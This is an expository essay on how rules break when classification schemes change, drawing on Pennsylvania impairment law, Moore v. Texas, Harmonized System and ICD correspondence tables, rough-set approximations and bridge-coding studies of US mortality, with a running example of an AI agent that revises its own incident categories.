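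A following reference suits a rule whose author wants its coverage to grow as someone else learns more. For example, a company that blocks every file on its security team's list of known malware would want the rule to follow the current list rather than pin last year's. The team knows more about malware than the rule's author, who wants the rule to cover each new virus the team adds.

An agent that revises its own scheme is a much worse candidate. The Pennsylvania court worried about editions ten weeks apart, and an agent could produce several in a day. The acceptance test in EvoOntology checks only the score on validation questions, which may have nothing to do with the rule. Arizona's solution doesn't carry over easily either. The word "should" protects a worker because a doctor can decide that the manual doesn't fit. If software sends incidents to a human based on their labels, nobody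 exercises that discretion.

### A pinned reference needs upkeep

US federal agencies often make a private technical standard binding by citing it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), this covers only the edition approved by the Director of the Federal Register, not later revisions. The Code also requires the agency to give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and to state where people can examine a copy. The section titled *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) requires an agency that wants to change the publication to publish notice and seek approval.

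Pennsylvania switched to a pinned reference after the *Protz* ruling. A 2018 law names the sixth edition, second printing, of the impairment manual and lowers the threshold for total disability from 50 to 35 percent. Pinning makes this sort of adjustment possible because legislators can read the scale before they choose a threshold, whereas a following reference applies their threshold to editions that haven't been written yet.

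The pinned edition was soon out of date, because the medical association issued a new version in July 2021. In *AMA Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment 6th edition* (2021), the Pennsylvania Medical Society told doctors to keep using the April 2009 printing until the legislature amended the law, and said it was working to resolve the inconsistency. Five years later, the old printing was still binding. Sherri Connelly, who injured her wrist in 1994, argued that a version without updates could become obsolete. McCullough (2026), in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, rejected her challenge because legislators may adopt an existing standard as their own. The pinned reference is therefore lawful, even if it no longer reflects current medicine.

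Somebody also has to keep the old scheme usable. The American Medical Association advertises, in *AMA Guides® Editorial Panel selection process*, a subscription that includes the 2008 text and later updates, so Pennsylvania's doctors can still consult it. Even with a pinned text, doctors have room for judgment. Connelly's doctor decided one table didn't adequately represent her injury and used another, which gave a higher rating.

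A company that pins its incident rule to the March scheme has to keep the scheme's definitions, along with the agent's instructions, its search functions and the model that applied them. It also has to classify every new incident under the March scheme, as well as under whatever scheme the agent now uses for other work. If the supplier withdraws the model, the company can only approximate the old scheme with another model and check how well the new classifications match the old ones.

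New kinds of incident can be hard to classify even when the old scheme runs perfectly. Suppose an employee pastes a payroll file into an outside AI service, and no person at the service reads it. The March definition requires that "someone" saw or could have seen the data. Its author probably wasn't thinking about software, so it's unclear whether the pinned text covers this incident.

### When the pinned edition decides a death sentence

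The US Supreme Court banned the execution of intellectually disabled people in 2002 and left the states to decide how to identify them. Two years later, Texas's highest criminal court adopted a definition from a 1992 clinical manual and added seven questions of its own, such as whether the person could lie effectively. After a hearing in 2014, a lower court used current manuals and found that Bobby James Moore, whom a jury had sentenced to death, was intellectually disabled. The higher court rejected that finding, in part because the lower court had not used the state's older test.

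The U.S. Supreme Court overturned this decision in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). The majority held that current medical standards limit a state's discretion, though a state need not adopt everything in the latest manual. It noted that Texas itself required the latest edition of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual for juveniles in its justice system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) reports that when the case returned in 2019, the Court concluded that Moore was intellectually disabled.

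The majority found that, besides using an outdated edition, the Texas court had departed from the older clinical standards it claimed to apply, and that its seven questions had no medical or legal source. Chief Justice Roberts, who dissented, agreed that the seven questions were unacceptable but objected to basing a constitutional ruling solely on what the majority took to be medical consensus. He thought clinicians should determine clinical standards, but judges should determine what the Constitution requires.

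Roberts's objection is another form of the Pennsylvania court's worry about delegation. The majority partly avoids the problem by saying that a judge must consider the current manuals but need not follow every line. That compromise seems sensible where a person decides each case and gives reasons. A company could copy it by having the agent's current label trigger a review in which a human decides whether the rule applies.

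### Criteria in the rule itself

Criteria make a rule independent of the scheme's labels. If the incident rule states what counts as an exposure, the agent can rename or rearrange its categories without changing the rule's text or intended coverage. An employee can also read the rule and know roughly what to report. The drawback is that the agent has to check every incident against the criteria separately, because the label it uses for other purposes no longer determines whether the rule applies.

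An exact criterion can still pick out the wrong thing. Florida once treated nobody with an IQ score above 70 as intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), writing that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number", as the Congressional Research Service recounts. An IQ test has a margin of error. Moore's score of 74, for example, stood for a range from 69 to 79, so a strict cutoff at 70 would have excluded him even though his true score might have been below it.

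A criterion may also leave out how to measure what it mentions. Alabama's definition of intellectual disability requires "an IQ of 70 or below", along with other conditions. Joseph Smith's five IQ scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. They average 74.6, but the margin of error on the lowest extends down to 69. A federal court considered all the scores together with other evidence and found him intellectually disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without deciding how courts should treat several scores. Justice Sotomayor noted in her concurring opinion that all the parties agreed no single method was required.

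The same gap would appear in a rule about incidents that expose "more than 100 customer records". One version of an agent might count each database row as a record, and the next might count all rows for the same customer as one record. This would change which incidents the rule covers, even though the threshold would still be 100.

Some terms in a criterion may also name categories from other schemes. For example, "protected data" may refer to a register that the agent maintains. If the agent removes salary data from the register, a rule that uses the term no longer covers the payroll folder, even though the rule seemed unrelated to the agent's labels. The rule's author must therefore trace each important term to its source and decide whether to pin it, follow it or define it.

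### Decided cases

A list of decided cases specifies the results a rule must give but not the terms used to reach them. The rule's author records that the open payroll folder requires a report and the misdirected brochure does not, and any later scheme has to produce those results. The list still works if the company changes its model, labels and whole method of sorting. AgentOnto's retention checks apply this idea to an agent's updates.

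Each entry has to describe what happened in enough detail for somebody to reclassify it. "Incident 412: data exposure" is useless once the "data exposure" category is gone. "A payroll folder was open to all staff for a week" is much better, and adding whether anyone opened the folder would help. If nobody did, the case also shows how to read "could have seen".

Cases leave much open, however. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe an incident, such as whether the data left the company and whether it concerned employees. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If the author decides 50 of them, 974 remain, and a scheme could treat those in 2⁹⁷⁴ ways without contradicting any decided case. A sensible reader would rule out nearly all of these by comparing new incidents with similar old ones, but an agent that revises its categories changes which incidents count as similar.

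Old decisions can also be wrong from the start or become wrong later. If the company later decides that a locked office is enough protection for a printed salary list, someone has to openly overrule the earlier case. Otherwise every new scheme must reproduce a result that nobody wants. Criteria and cases work better together, since the criteria explain why the cases were decided as they were and the cases show what the author meant by the criteria.

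### Codes that keep their meaning

All this is easier if a code never changes its meaning. In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998), James Cimino, a specialist in medical computing, argued for this requirement, which he called concept permanence. A concept's maintainers may improve its name or mark it inactive, but they may not delete it or reuse its code for something else.

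One of his examples is non-A, non-B hepatitis, a diagnosis that doctors used before they could test for hepatitis C. Many patients given that diagnosis had hepatitis C, but a hospital can't assume that all of them did. Renaming the old concept "hepatitis C" would therefore give old records a diagnosis that no doctor had made. Deleting the concept would leave records that nobody could interpret. The hospital should keep the old concept, stop using it for new patients, and give hepatitis C its own code.

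Cimino also objected to categories such as "not elsewhere classified". They are defined only by what the other categories leave out, so their meaning shifts whenever somebody changes the rest of the scheme. For example, the incident desk's "other" kept its name through the revision, but it gained the salary list on the printer and lost the brochure. If a second company rule exempts "other" incidents from review, the salary list is now exempt. The desk can keep "other" but give it a new code in each edition.

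Cimino also requires that codes carry no information about a concept's place in the scheme. In the Harmonized System, the first two digits of white chocolate's code, 1704, stand for the chapter on sugar, so moving it to the chapter on cocoa would change the code. An arbitrary code could stay the same after the move, and so could any rule that cited it.

Making codes permanent keeps changes visible, but it doesn't by itself keep a rule working. An inactive code receives no new cases, so a rule that cites it will stop applying to new cases without warning unless the software reports an error.

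### Choosing for the incident rule

The company can work through the choice in five steps.

1. State the rule's purpose without using the scheme's labels. Here, a human should find out quickly when protected data may have reached someone who had no right to it.
2. Write criteria that a person could apply to one case. The old definition of "data exposure" already provides them, so the company can copy it into the rule. It should also settle whether an outside AI service counts as "someone".
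3. Find out who can change each remaining term, and follow their changes only if the company would accept one it hasn't seen. If the legal department maintains the register of protected data and announces its changes, the rule can follow the register. If the agent can edit the register, the rule should name a dated copy.
4. Attach decided cases with their full facts. The payroll folder and the salary list require a report, and the brochure does not. The company should add some borderline cases, including the payroll file in the outside AI service.
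5. Keep the March scheme running for this rule until the agent applies the new criteria correctly to those cases. Name a person to maintain it and set a date to review it. If the software can't return an answer about an incident, a human should see that incident too.

The rule would then require a report to a human within a day whenever any person or outside system saw, or could have seen, data on the protected register without a right to see it, however the desk categorizes the incident.

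## Comparing the old and new categories

The company still runs its March scheme to apply the incident rule. To retire the scheme, someone has to work out which new categories, if any, cover the same incidents. Statistical offices and customs authorities make such comparisons with a correspondence table, which lists the old categories that contribute, wholly or in part, to each new one.

### Reading a table in both directions

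The World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* compares the 2022 and 2028 editions of the Harmonized System. Its backward table starts from the new subheadings and lists the old subheadings that supply their goods. Its forward table contains the same pairs but starts from the old subheadings. These are some entries from the backward table:

| HS 2028 subheading | HS 2022 subheadings that supply its goods |
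|---|---|
| 8509.50 (electric toothbrushes) | ex 8509.80 |
| 8509.80 | ex 8509.80 |
| 0708.90 | 0708.90, ex 1201.90 |
| 2931.81 | 2931.51 |

The prefix "ex" means that the category on the left covers only part of the category on the right. Electric toothbrushes used to fall under 8509.80 and now have their own subheading, so a rule that still cites only 8509.80 no longer covers them, even though that number still exists. Subheading 0708.90 also keeps its number, but it now includes immature soya beans, which moved from 1201.90. In the last row, only the number changes, so no prefix is needed.

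In a forward table the old category is on the left, so "ex" before a new category means that only some of its goods come from the old one. The World Customs Organization's *Correlating the 2017 Version to the 2022 Version of the Harmonized System* (2020) lists three destinations for old subheading 0307.91: 0307.91, ex 0307.21 and ex 0309.90. All the goods in the new 0307.91 come from the old 0307.91, while the other two destinations also include goods from elsewhere. Old 0307.21 has a single destination, ex 0307.21, so all its goods stay together, but a rule that switches from the old 0307.21 to the new one will cover additional goods.

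The forward table is enough for a rule about one old category. If none of the new categories listed there is marked "ex", the rule carries over exactly to them. For a rule about several old categories, someone also has to trace each partly matching new category back to its old ones, because the rest of it may come from another old category that the rule covers. For example, a rule about old 1201.90 alone has no exact equivalent, since immature soya beans now share 0708.90 with other vegetables, but a rule about both old 1201.90 and old 0708.90 can cite both new subheadings, at least as far as this change goes.

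The customs tables are a guide with no legal status. While drafting them, member countries disagreed about where a few goods belong under the 2022 edition. The tables include every classification that several members supported, so a row may not be correct in every country. So wide a range of products may move into one new heading, 21.07, that the tables list only the chapters they might come from.

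To build a table for an agent's categories, someone takes each old category and asks which new categories could receive any of its cases. Labels are a poor guide here. HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, from the US health department, takes the complete meaning of a medical code to include every condition that belongs under it according to its title, instructional notes and index entries. For the incident desk, the forward table looks like this:

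| Old category | New categories that receive its incidents |
|---|---|
| Data exposure | ex External disclosure, ex Permission error, ex Other |
| Access fault | ex External disclosure, ex Permission error |
| Other | ex External disclosure, ex Other |

Every entry has "ex", so each new category takes incidents from more than one old category. For example, an access fault becomes an external disclosure if a faulty permission lets an outsider see something harmless.

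### When a rule carries over exactly

A category scheme puts every possible case in exactly one category. A rule written in the old categories carries over exactly to the new ones if and only if each new category falls entirely inside or entirely outside the set of cases the rule covers.

This holds because, if *R* is a union of new categories, a rule that names those categories covers exactly *R*. Conversely, a rule written only in new categories covers every case in the categories it names and no others, so it can match *R* only if *R* is a union of new categories.

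This restates the earlier condition on individual cases in terms of sets. It also applies to a rule stated as criteria, because *R* doesn't have to come from the old categories. The condition fails if any new category has some cases inside *R* and some outside.

The condition also explains why every rule about whole old categories survives a split. The *R* of such a rule is a union of old categories. After a split, each old category is a union of new ones, so *R* is also a union of new categories.

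A merger combines several whole old categories into a new one. It is safe only if the rule covered all of those categories or none of them. Otherwise, the new category straddles *R*.

After a mixture, the rule must also have treated all the old categories that contribute to the same new category alike, but here the requirement can extend across several new categories. If old categories *A* and *B* both contribute to one new category, and *B* and *C* both contribute to another, the rule must have treated all three alike.

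Two old categories are linked if they contribute to the same new one, and all categories connected by such links form a group. A rule can cover or omit each old category, so *m* categories allow 2^*m* possible rules. A rule carries over only if it covers or omits each group as a whole, so with *g* groups, only 2^*g* of those rules carry over.

If ten categories only split, they form ten groups, and all 1,024 rules carry over. If two of the ten merge, 512 do. If a mixture links all ten, the only survivors are the rule that covers everything and the rule that covers nothing. Real rules probably do better than these counts suggest, since authors often treat neighboring categories alike. (The groups are also useful for metrics, because each has the same contents under both schemes.)

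The incident desk's three old categories form a single group, so two of the eight possible rules carry over. The rule about data exposures does not.

### Code by code from ICD-9 to ICD-10

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, describe how the classification of deaths changed when the United States adopted ICD-10 in 1999. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, but the changes went in several directions:

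| Condition | ICD-9 | ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myocardial infarction (heart attack) | 410 | I21.0 to I21.4, I21.9 |
| Essential hypertension | 401.0, 401.1, 401.9 | I10 |
| Transient ischemic attacks | 435, circulatory diseases | G45.8 and G45.9, nervous system diseases |
| Septic shock | 785.5, ill-defined conditions | A41.9, unspecified septicemia |

Heart attacks used to have one code, 410, and now have six, most of which specify the site of the damage. A rule that cited 410 can cite all six instead. The three codes for hypertension became one. A rule that cited all three can cite the new code, but a rule that cited only malignant hypertension (401.0) has no exact replacement, because the new code also covers the other two types.

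Whether a rule can keep its old coverage can depend on how detailed the rule is allowed to be. Transient ischemic attacks, which are brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain, are an example. A rule about code 435 can switch to the two new codes. A rule about the whole chapter on circulatory diseases loses these attacks, because ICD-10 puts them in the nervous system chapter. Adding that chapter would also bring in Parkinson's disease and many other conditions, so no choice of whole ICD-10 chapters restores the old coverage. The rule can restore it by citing the circulatory chapter plus the two codes, if its format allows that.

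ICD-9 classified deaths from septic shock among ill-defined conditions. The later revision moved them to a code that also includes other deaths from septicemia, so a rule that still counts "septicemia" now includes them too.

Even the heart attack split is less clean than it looks from the codes. US hospitals and clinics record diagnoses in more detailed national versions, ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM. Fung and Richesson (2015) point out in *The ICD-10 Transition* that an infarction counted as acute for up to eight weeks after onset in ICD-9-CM but counts for only four in ICD-10-CM, a difference that can't be seen by comparing only the titles. A patient in the sixth week belonged under 410 but doesn't belong under the new codes for acute infarction.

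One example of a mixture, from the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), is the coding of spotting, or light bleeding, during pregnancy. ICD-9-CM has three codes for it, depending on whether the care involved a delivery, came before one, or was unspecified. ICD-10-CM has four, one for each trimester and one for an unspecified trimester. A rule about patients who delivered has no exact counterpart in codes that record only the trimester.

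A comparison of codes can also miss changes in the rules for assigning them. Suppose a doctor lists stomach cancer on the first line of a death certificate and breast cancer on the line below. Anderson and colleagues explain that ICD-9 assigned the death to breast cancer because it was on the lowest line used. ICD-10 treats both as primary cancers and assigns the death to a code for cancers of multiple sites. The death changes category even though the definitions of the two cancers stay the same. Only bridge coding shows how many deaths change category because of such rule changes.

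### Inner and outer approximations

When some new categories straddle a rule, whoever rewrites it in those categories has to cover too little or too much. Zdzisław Pawlak, a Polish computer scientist, developed rough set theory for sets that the available categories cannot describe exactly. His two approximations are

inner(*R*) = the union of all new categories *N* with *N* ⊆ *R*,

outer(*R*) = the union of all new categories *N* with *N* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅.

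The inner approximation consists of the new categories wholly inside the old set *R*, and the outer approximation consists of every new category that overlaps it. *Information-theoretic measures associated with rough set approximations* (2011) uses Pawlak's names, lower and upper approximation, and defines them equivalently as the largest union of categories inside the set and the smallest union that contains it. *R* always lies between the two approximations, and if they are equal, the rule carries over exactly.

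The inner and outer approximations can be far apart, as tuberculosis codes show. ICD-9-CM has seven codes for primary tuberculous infection, which record whether and how a laboratory confirmed it. ICD-10-CM has one, A15.7, because its designers deliberately dropped that detail. If a registry's rule covers only infections confirmed by bacterial culture, the inner approximation includes no primary infections and the outer one includes all of them, confirmed or not.

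Which approximation to use depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the incident desk's agent must not delete records of data exposures. If losing such a record is much worse than keeping a useless one, the ban should cover the outer approximation. If the agent may also close certain minor incidents without human review, that permission should cover only the inner approximation, so that the agent never closes an incident it previously had to pass on for review.

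These are the same precaution. If *R* is the set of forbidden cases, everything outside it is permitted, and

outer(*R*) = *U* \ inner(*U* \ *R*),

where the backslash means "except". Forbidding every category that touches the forbidden set leaves exactly the categories that lie wholly inside the permitted one.

But a prohibition doesn't always call for the outer approximation. If the company dismisses employees for a forbidden disclosure, someone could lose their job under the extended ban for something the old rule allowed. The inner approximation is fairer in that case, provided a person reviews the remaining disclosures individually.

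A single stray case can also make the outer approximation useless in practice. Suppose the desk's new "other" category receives 10,000 incidents a year and only one of them, a salary list left on a printer, was a data exposure under the old scheme. The outer approximation of the reporting rule then includes all 10,000. Each of the desk's three new categories mixes old data exposures with other incidents, so the inner approximation is empty and the outer one sends every incident to a human within a day.

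One response is to tolerate some misclassification. *Variable Precision Rough Set Model in Information Tables with Missing Values* (Kusunoki and Inuiguchi, 2011) builds on a model by Ziarko that does this. In the simplest version, the rule covers a new category *N* only if the share |*R* ∩ *N*| / |*N*| reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent, the rule no longer covers "other", so the human no longer receives 9,999 irrelevant incidents, but doesn't receive the salary list either. Such an omission may be acceptable in a statistic, but a reporting rule needs another way to catch the list.

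It is safer to use the approximations to decide which cases need individual attention. The rule applies to everything in the inner approximation and to nothing outside the outer one, so only cases between the two need checking against the rule's criteria. This saves a lot of work after a revision with few straddling categories. It saves none at the incident desk, where every incident lies between the two approximations.

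### How far to trust official mappings

The General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) are the US government's files for translating between ICD-9-CM, which has about 14,500 diagnosis codes, and ICD-10-CM, which has about 70,000. Their user's guide says that "GEMs are not crosswalks" and compares them to a two-way dictionary, in which the translations depend on which word a reader looks up.

This explains a large difference between the forward and backward files, which Fung and Richesson measured:

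| | Forward file (old to new) | Backward file (new to old) |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM codes included | 13,409 (92.0%) | 10,949 (75.0%) |
| ICD-10-CM codes included | 16,614 (23.8%) | 69,154 (99.0%) |
| Pairs of codes | 23,330 | 78,034 |

Only 18,484 pairs appear in both GEM files. A table of shared cases would have to contain the same pairs in both directions, because if *A* shares cases with *B*, then *B* shares cases with *A*. The GEMs instead list plausible translations of each code, and a good translation in one direction may be poor in the other.

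In an example from *Conversion of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's Quality Indicators* (Utter, Cox and colleagues, 2018), the forward file translates the old code for ulcerative colitis, 556.9, as ulcerative colitis without complications. The backward file maps six more codes to 556.9, including those for colitis with rectal bleeding, an obstruction or an abscess. Using only the forward file to convert a rule about ulcerative colitis would therefore exclude many of the sickest patients.

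Each pair of codes in the GEMs has a five-digit flag. *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* explains that 00000 marks an exact equivalent and 10000 an approximate one. Approximate matches made up more than 90 percent of the ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM mappings in the 2009 edition, according to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*. The flag doesn't show which cases differ, so it isn't enough to determine whether a particular rule keeps its meaning.

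Other digits in the flag indicate combinations of codes. For instance, the new code for severe sepsis with septic shock corresponds to two old codes used together. To apply the exactness condition here, an analyst has to treat each complete combination of codes as a category, rather than each single code, because one patient can have several codes.

In *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018) analyzed codes that internists had billed to Medicaid in Illinois and found that a quarter had "convoluted" mappings, with several old and new codes tangled together. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* reports that an earlier analysis of Illinois Medicaid diagnoses by Boyd and colleagues had put the share at 36 percent. The share ranges from under 10 percent in hematology to over 60 percent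 in obstetrics.

Practicing internists then reviewed 295 codes for Caskey's team. They judged that 43 percent lost clinical detail, led to categories they couldn't meaningfully tell apart, or changed meaning. For example, "pain in joint involving multiple sites" became "pain in unspecified joint". Because 235 of the 295 codes came from the convoluted group, the 43 percent figure can't be used as an error rate for the GEMs as a whole. The internists also disagreed a good deal at first, with an initial agreement score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even experts with both definitions in front of them may need to discuss whether a category has kept its meaning.

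Utter and colleagues tested the mappings on indicators of hospital quality, which are closer to rules. They converted 101 indicators, which together use 212 sets of codes, and 77 clinicians and coding specialists helped review the automated results. The reviewers' additions and deletions changed 115 of the sets, or 54 percent. Some mapped codes applied to the wrong age group or part of the body. For a few indicators, the new codes could not express the old concept, so the team had to reformulate those indicators.

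Better use of the GEM files can make translations more accurate. Fung, Richesson and colleagues (2016), in *Preparing for the ICD-10-CM Transition*, translated 32 sets of codes that clinical trials used to identify patients. They measured precision, the share of proposed codes that were valid, and recall, the share of valid codes that a method found. An inner approximation is meant to have perfect precision, and an outer one perfect recall. Using both GEM files gave higher precision and recall than using only the forward file. Following further chains of related codes raised recall but lowered precision. The best method's F-score, which combines the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67, and every method still needed human validation.

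Converting categories through a third scheme can add errors. *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* translated Read codes, an older system used by British family doctors, into ICD-10. Direct mapping gave imprecise or incorrect codes in 31 percent of cases, while an automatic route through SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, gave imprecise or missing codes in 65.9 percent. Missing entries caused much of the problem, but chaining mappings would be risky even with complete tables, because two categories that overlap with a third may not overlap with each other. Fresh meat and frozen meat both overlap with cattle meat, for example, but not with each other. An agent that revises its scheme every week should therefore compare the latest version directly with the one the rule refers to, rather than chain together a year of weekly tables.

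### Mapping with language models

Language models can draft a correspondence table, but the published results don't yet support using such a table unchecked. In *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping*, Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues (2026) mapped codes between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM and between Australia's version of ICD-10 and ICD-11. For each source code, their system collects a short list of target codes with similar descriptions. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then selects every code on the list that describes the same or a highly similar condition. It can also select none.

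Precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 and recall from 0.53 to 0.85 across three chapters and both mapping directions. The system did best when mapping digestive diseases from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, where about 29% of the pairs it proposed were absent from the GEMs and it missed about 15% of the pairs in the GEMs.

Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. When the system chose a broader parent code, 11 to 37 percent of those choices were valid parents of the expected code. For the Australian codes, the researchers made their answer key by chaining two official tables, so the key may contain mistakes. Larger models might also do better, though the study tested only one.

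For someone revising a rule, a missing pair is usually more dangerous than a wrong one, because a reviewer can see and delete a wrong pair, but a missing pair can hide that cases have moved. The system found at least one match for 98 to 100 percent of source codes, but this figure counts a code as matched even if it has one correct match and three missing ones. A simpler method that always listed the five most similar codes found 90 percent of the digestive pairs, compared with the model's 85 percent, although only 21 percent of the simpler method's suggestions were correct. When an omission would have serious consequences, the longer list may be the better starting point.

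Purja Pun and colleagues compared only equivalent chapters. They also excluded codes that had moved entirely to another chapter, as happened with transient ischemic attacks. They consider such codes few, but a rule may depend on one of them. The model chose from the codes' descriptions, so it had little chance of detecting a change that appears only in the notes, as a new time limit might. Anyone checking a drafted table should therefore read the notes for both categories and search for matches outside the expected chapter.

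## Classifying the same cases twice to measure the break

A correspondence table shows which old and new categories share cases, but not how many. In the incident desk's table, the entry for data exposures that become permission errors is the same whether this happens once a year or every other day. To count these cases, the company needs bridge coding, which means classifying a set of real incidents under both schemes.

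Most experience with bridge coding comes from coding causes of death. Anderson and colleagues trace published US studies back at least to the fifth revision of the ICD, which the US adopted in 1939. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* reports that the United States and England and Wales have done bridge coding for every revision since the eighth, but most European countries have not. A country without its own study can't safely use another's results, since doctors fill in certificates differently and coders interpret the ICD differently. A company should be just as wary of using a software supplier's figures from other customers.

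### The procedure and the ratio

A bridge-coding study has five steps.

1. Draw the records. They should be recent, include the original description of each case, and cover every category that matters to the rule.
2. Classify each record under both schemes, without using one label to choose the other.
3. Cross-tabulate the results, with a row for each old category and a column for each new one.
4. Compute a ratio for each pair of counterpart categories, with a margin of error.
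5. Read the cases that moved and find out why they moved.

The ratio in step 4 is the comparability ratio,

*C* = *D*(new) / *D*(old),

where *D*(new) is the number of cases in a category under the new scheme and *D*(old) is the number in its counterpart under the old one. A ratio of 1.10 means that the new scheme puts 10 percent more of the same cases in the category.

Before counting, someone has to decide which old and new categories correspond. The US list of causes for ICD-9 had a single category for accidents and adverse effects, but the list for ICD-10 separates the two. Dividing the number of deaths in the new accidents category by the number in the old combined category would have shown a drop that came from the change in the list, not from a change in the ICD. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by specifying the ICD-9 codes that correspond to each cause on the new list.

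The cross-tabulation also supplies the margin of error. For one pair of categories, let *a* be the number of cases in both, *b* the number only in the old one, and *c* the number only in the new one. Then *C* = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*). A first-order Taylor approximation, the method behind the US figures, gives a standard error of about

√[*a*(1 − *C*)² + *bC*² + *c*] / (*a* + *b*).

When *C* is close to 1, the first term almost disappears, and the error depends on the cases that changed category. Cases that stayed in the same category add hardly any uncertainty, so bridge coding is much more precise than comparing two separate samples.

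Analysts lose this advantage when they treat the two counts as if they came from different cases. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* compares two versions of a list of serious childhood conditions, using US deaths from 1996 that have codes from both editions. The number of deaths from neurological and neuromuscular conditions fell from 2,466 to 2,337, and the paper reports that the difference was not statistically significant. But its margin of error is about as wide as it would be if the counts came from different sets of deaths. Because both counts cover the same deaths, a net loss of 129 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

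### The US deaths of 1996

To measure the break from the 1999 switch to ICD-10, Anderson and colleagues took the deaths of 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and classified them again under ICD-10.

Software did most of the classification. One program assigned a code to each condition on the death certificate. A second used decision tables to select the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Mortality statistics usually count only this cause, so each death appears once.

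The programs rejected about 20 percent of the records, more than 450,000, and left them for people to code by hand. Human coders had finished only 13,703 of these when the preliminary report came out. The researchers also removed about 40,000 records of deaths that doctors had first certified as "pending investigation" or attributed to a cause that later proved wrong. The ICD-9 codes reflected the corrected certificates, but the ICD-10 software received the original entries, so any difference between the two codes would have come from the new information rather than the new edition.

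This left 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80 percent. These are some of the results:

| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 71,804 | 49,954 | 0.6957 |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.8343 |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 |
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
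| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |

A ratio near 1 can still involve many people. The new edition moved a net 8,841 deaths out of heart disease, only 1.4 percent of that category's total. It also changed the ranking of causes. Alzheimer's disease, which was not among the ten leading causes of death under ICD-9, came eighth under ICD-10, and chronic liver disease dropped out of the ten. A program that funded research into the ten leading causes would have changed its priorities even though the same people had died of the same illnesses.

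### The missing fifth

The software didn't reject records at random. The fifth of all deaths that it rejected included many maternal deaths, deaths from complications of surgery and deaths from rare causes, along with certificates whose wording the programs didn't recognize. Anderson and colleagues left out the ratios for causes that the sample clearly represented poorly. For the rest, they assumed that the missing deaths in a category would have moved in much the same way as those in the sample.

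A later version of the file makes it possible to check this assumption. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Richardson, 2006) used 2,296,922 deaths from 1996 that had both codes, more than 99 percent of the total. CDC's *Comparability ratio* (2026) lists the final ratios for major causes, some of which hardly changed from the preliminary report. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia together went from 0.6982 to 0.6974, and the ratio for heart disease went from 0.9858 to 0.9852. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease rose a little, to 1.5812.

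The assumption did much worse for viral hepatitis. The fuller file has 3,769 of these deaths under ICD-9 and 2,693 under ICD-10, a ratio of 0.71. The preliminary sample contained only 1,346 of the 3,769, and its ratio of 0.83 understated the loss considerably.

An incident desk could easily make the same mistake. If the company drops the incidents its agent can't decide how to classify, only the easy ones remain in the study. Borderline incidents are probably more likely to change category, so the study would underestimate the break.

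The ratio also depends on the age of the records. "Alzheimer's-type dementia" counted as presenile dementia under ICD-9 but counts as Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10. Deaths from presenile dementia rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, so there were more deaths to reclassify by the time the edition changed. Anderson and colleagues estimated that a study of 1998 deaths would have found a ratio of at least 1.69 for Alzheimer's disease.

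### Why the deaths moved

Some deaths changed category because a condition, such as septic shock, got a code in a different part of the ICD. But many of the largest shifts came from changes in the rules for selecting the underlying cause. These changes could move a death even if the certificate, the disease and the category's name all stayed the same.

Pneumonia is the clearest case. It often kills people who are already seriously ill with something else. Under both editions, if the condition a coder first selects is a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, the coder selects that other condition instead. ICD-10 applies this rule to pneumonia much more broadly. If a certificate mentions both pneumonia and a stroke, coders generally attribute the death to the stroke under ICD-10, but often attributed it to pneumonia under ICD-9. The deaths no longer attributed to pneumonia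 moved mainly to heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease, septicemia, malnutrition and liver disease. The count of deaths from stroke and related conditions was almost 6 percent higher under ICD-10.

The same rule moved some deaths from pneumonia to accidents. Suppose an injured person develops pneumonia and dies two months later, and the doctor lists the injury only as a contributing condition. ICD-9 attributed such a death to the injury only if the injury had occurred less than four weeks earlier, while ICD-10 has no such limit.

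Heart disease gained deaths previously assigned to pneumonia but lost more through another rule. Coders pass over vague causes when the certificate gives a better one, and ICD-10 added cardiac arrest to the vague causes. A certificate that lists cardiac arrest and diabetes may therefore count as a heart disease death under ICD-9 and a diabetes death under ICD-10. ICD-10 also stopped treating sudden infant death syndrome as a vague cause, and its count rose by almost 4 percent.

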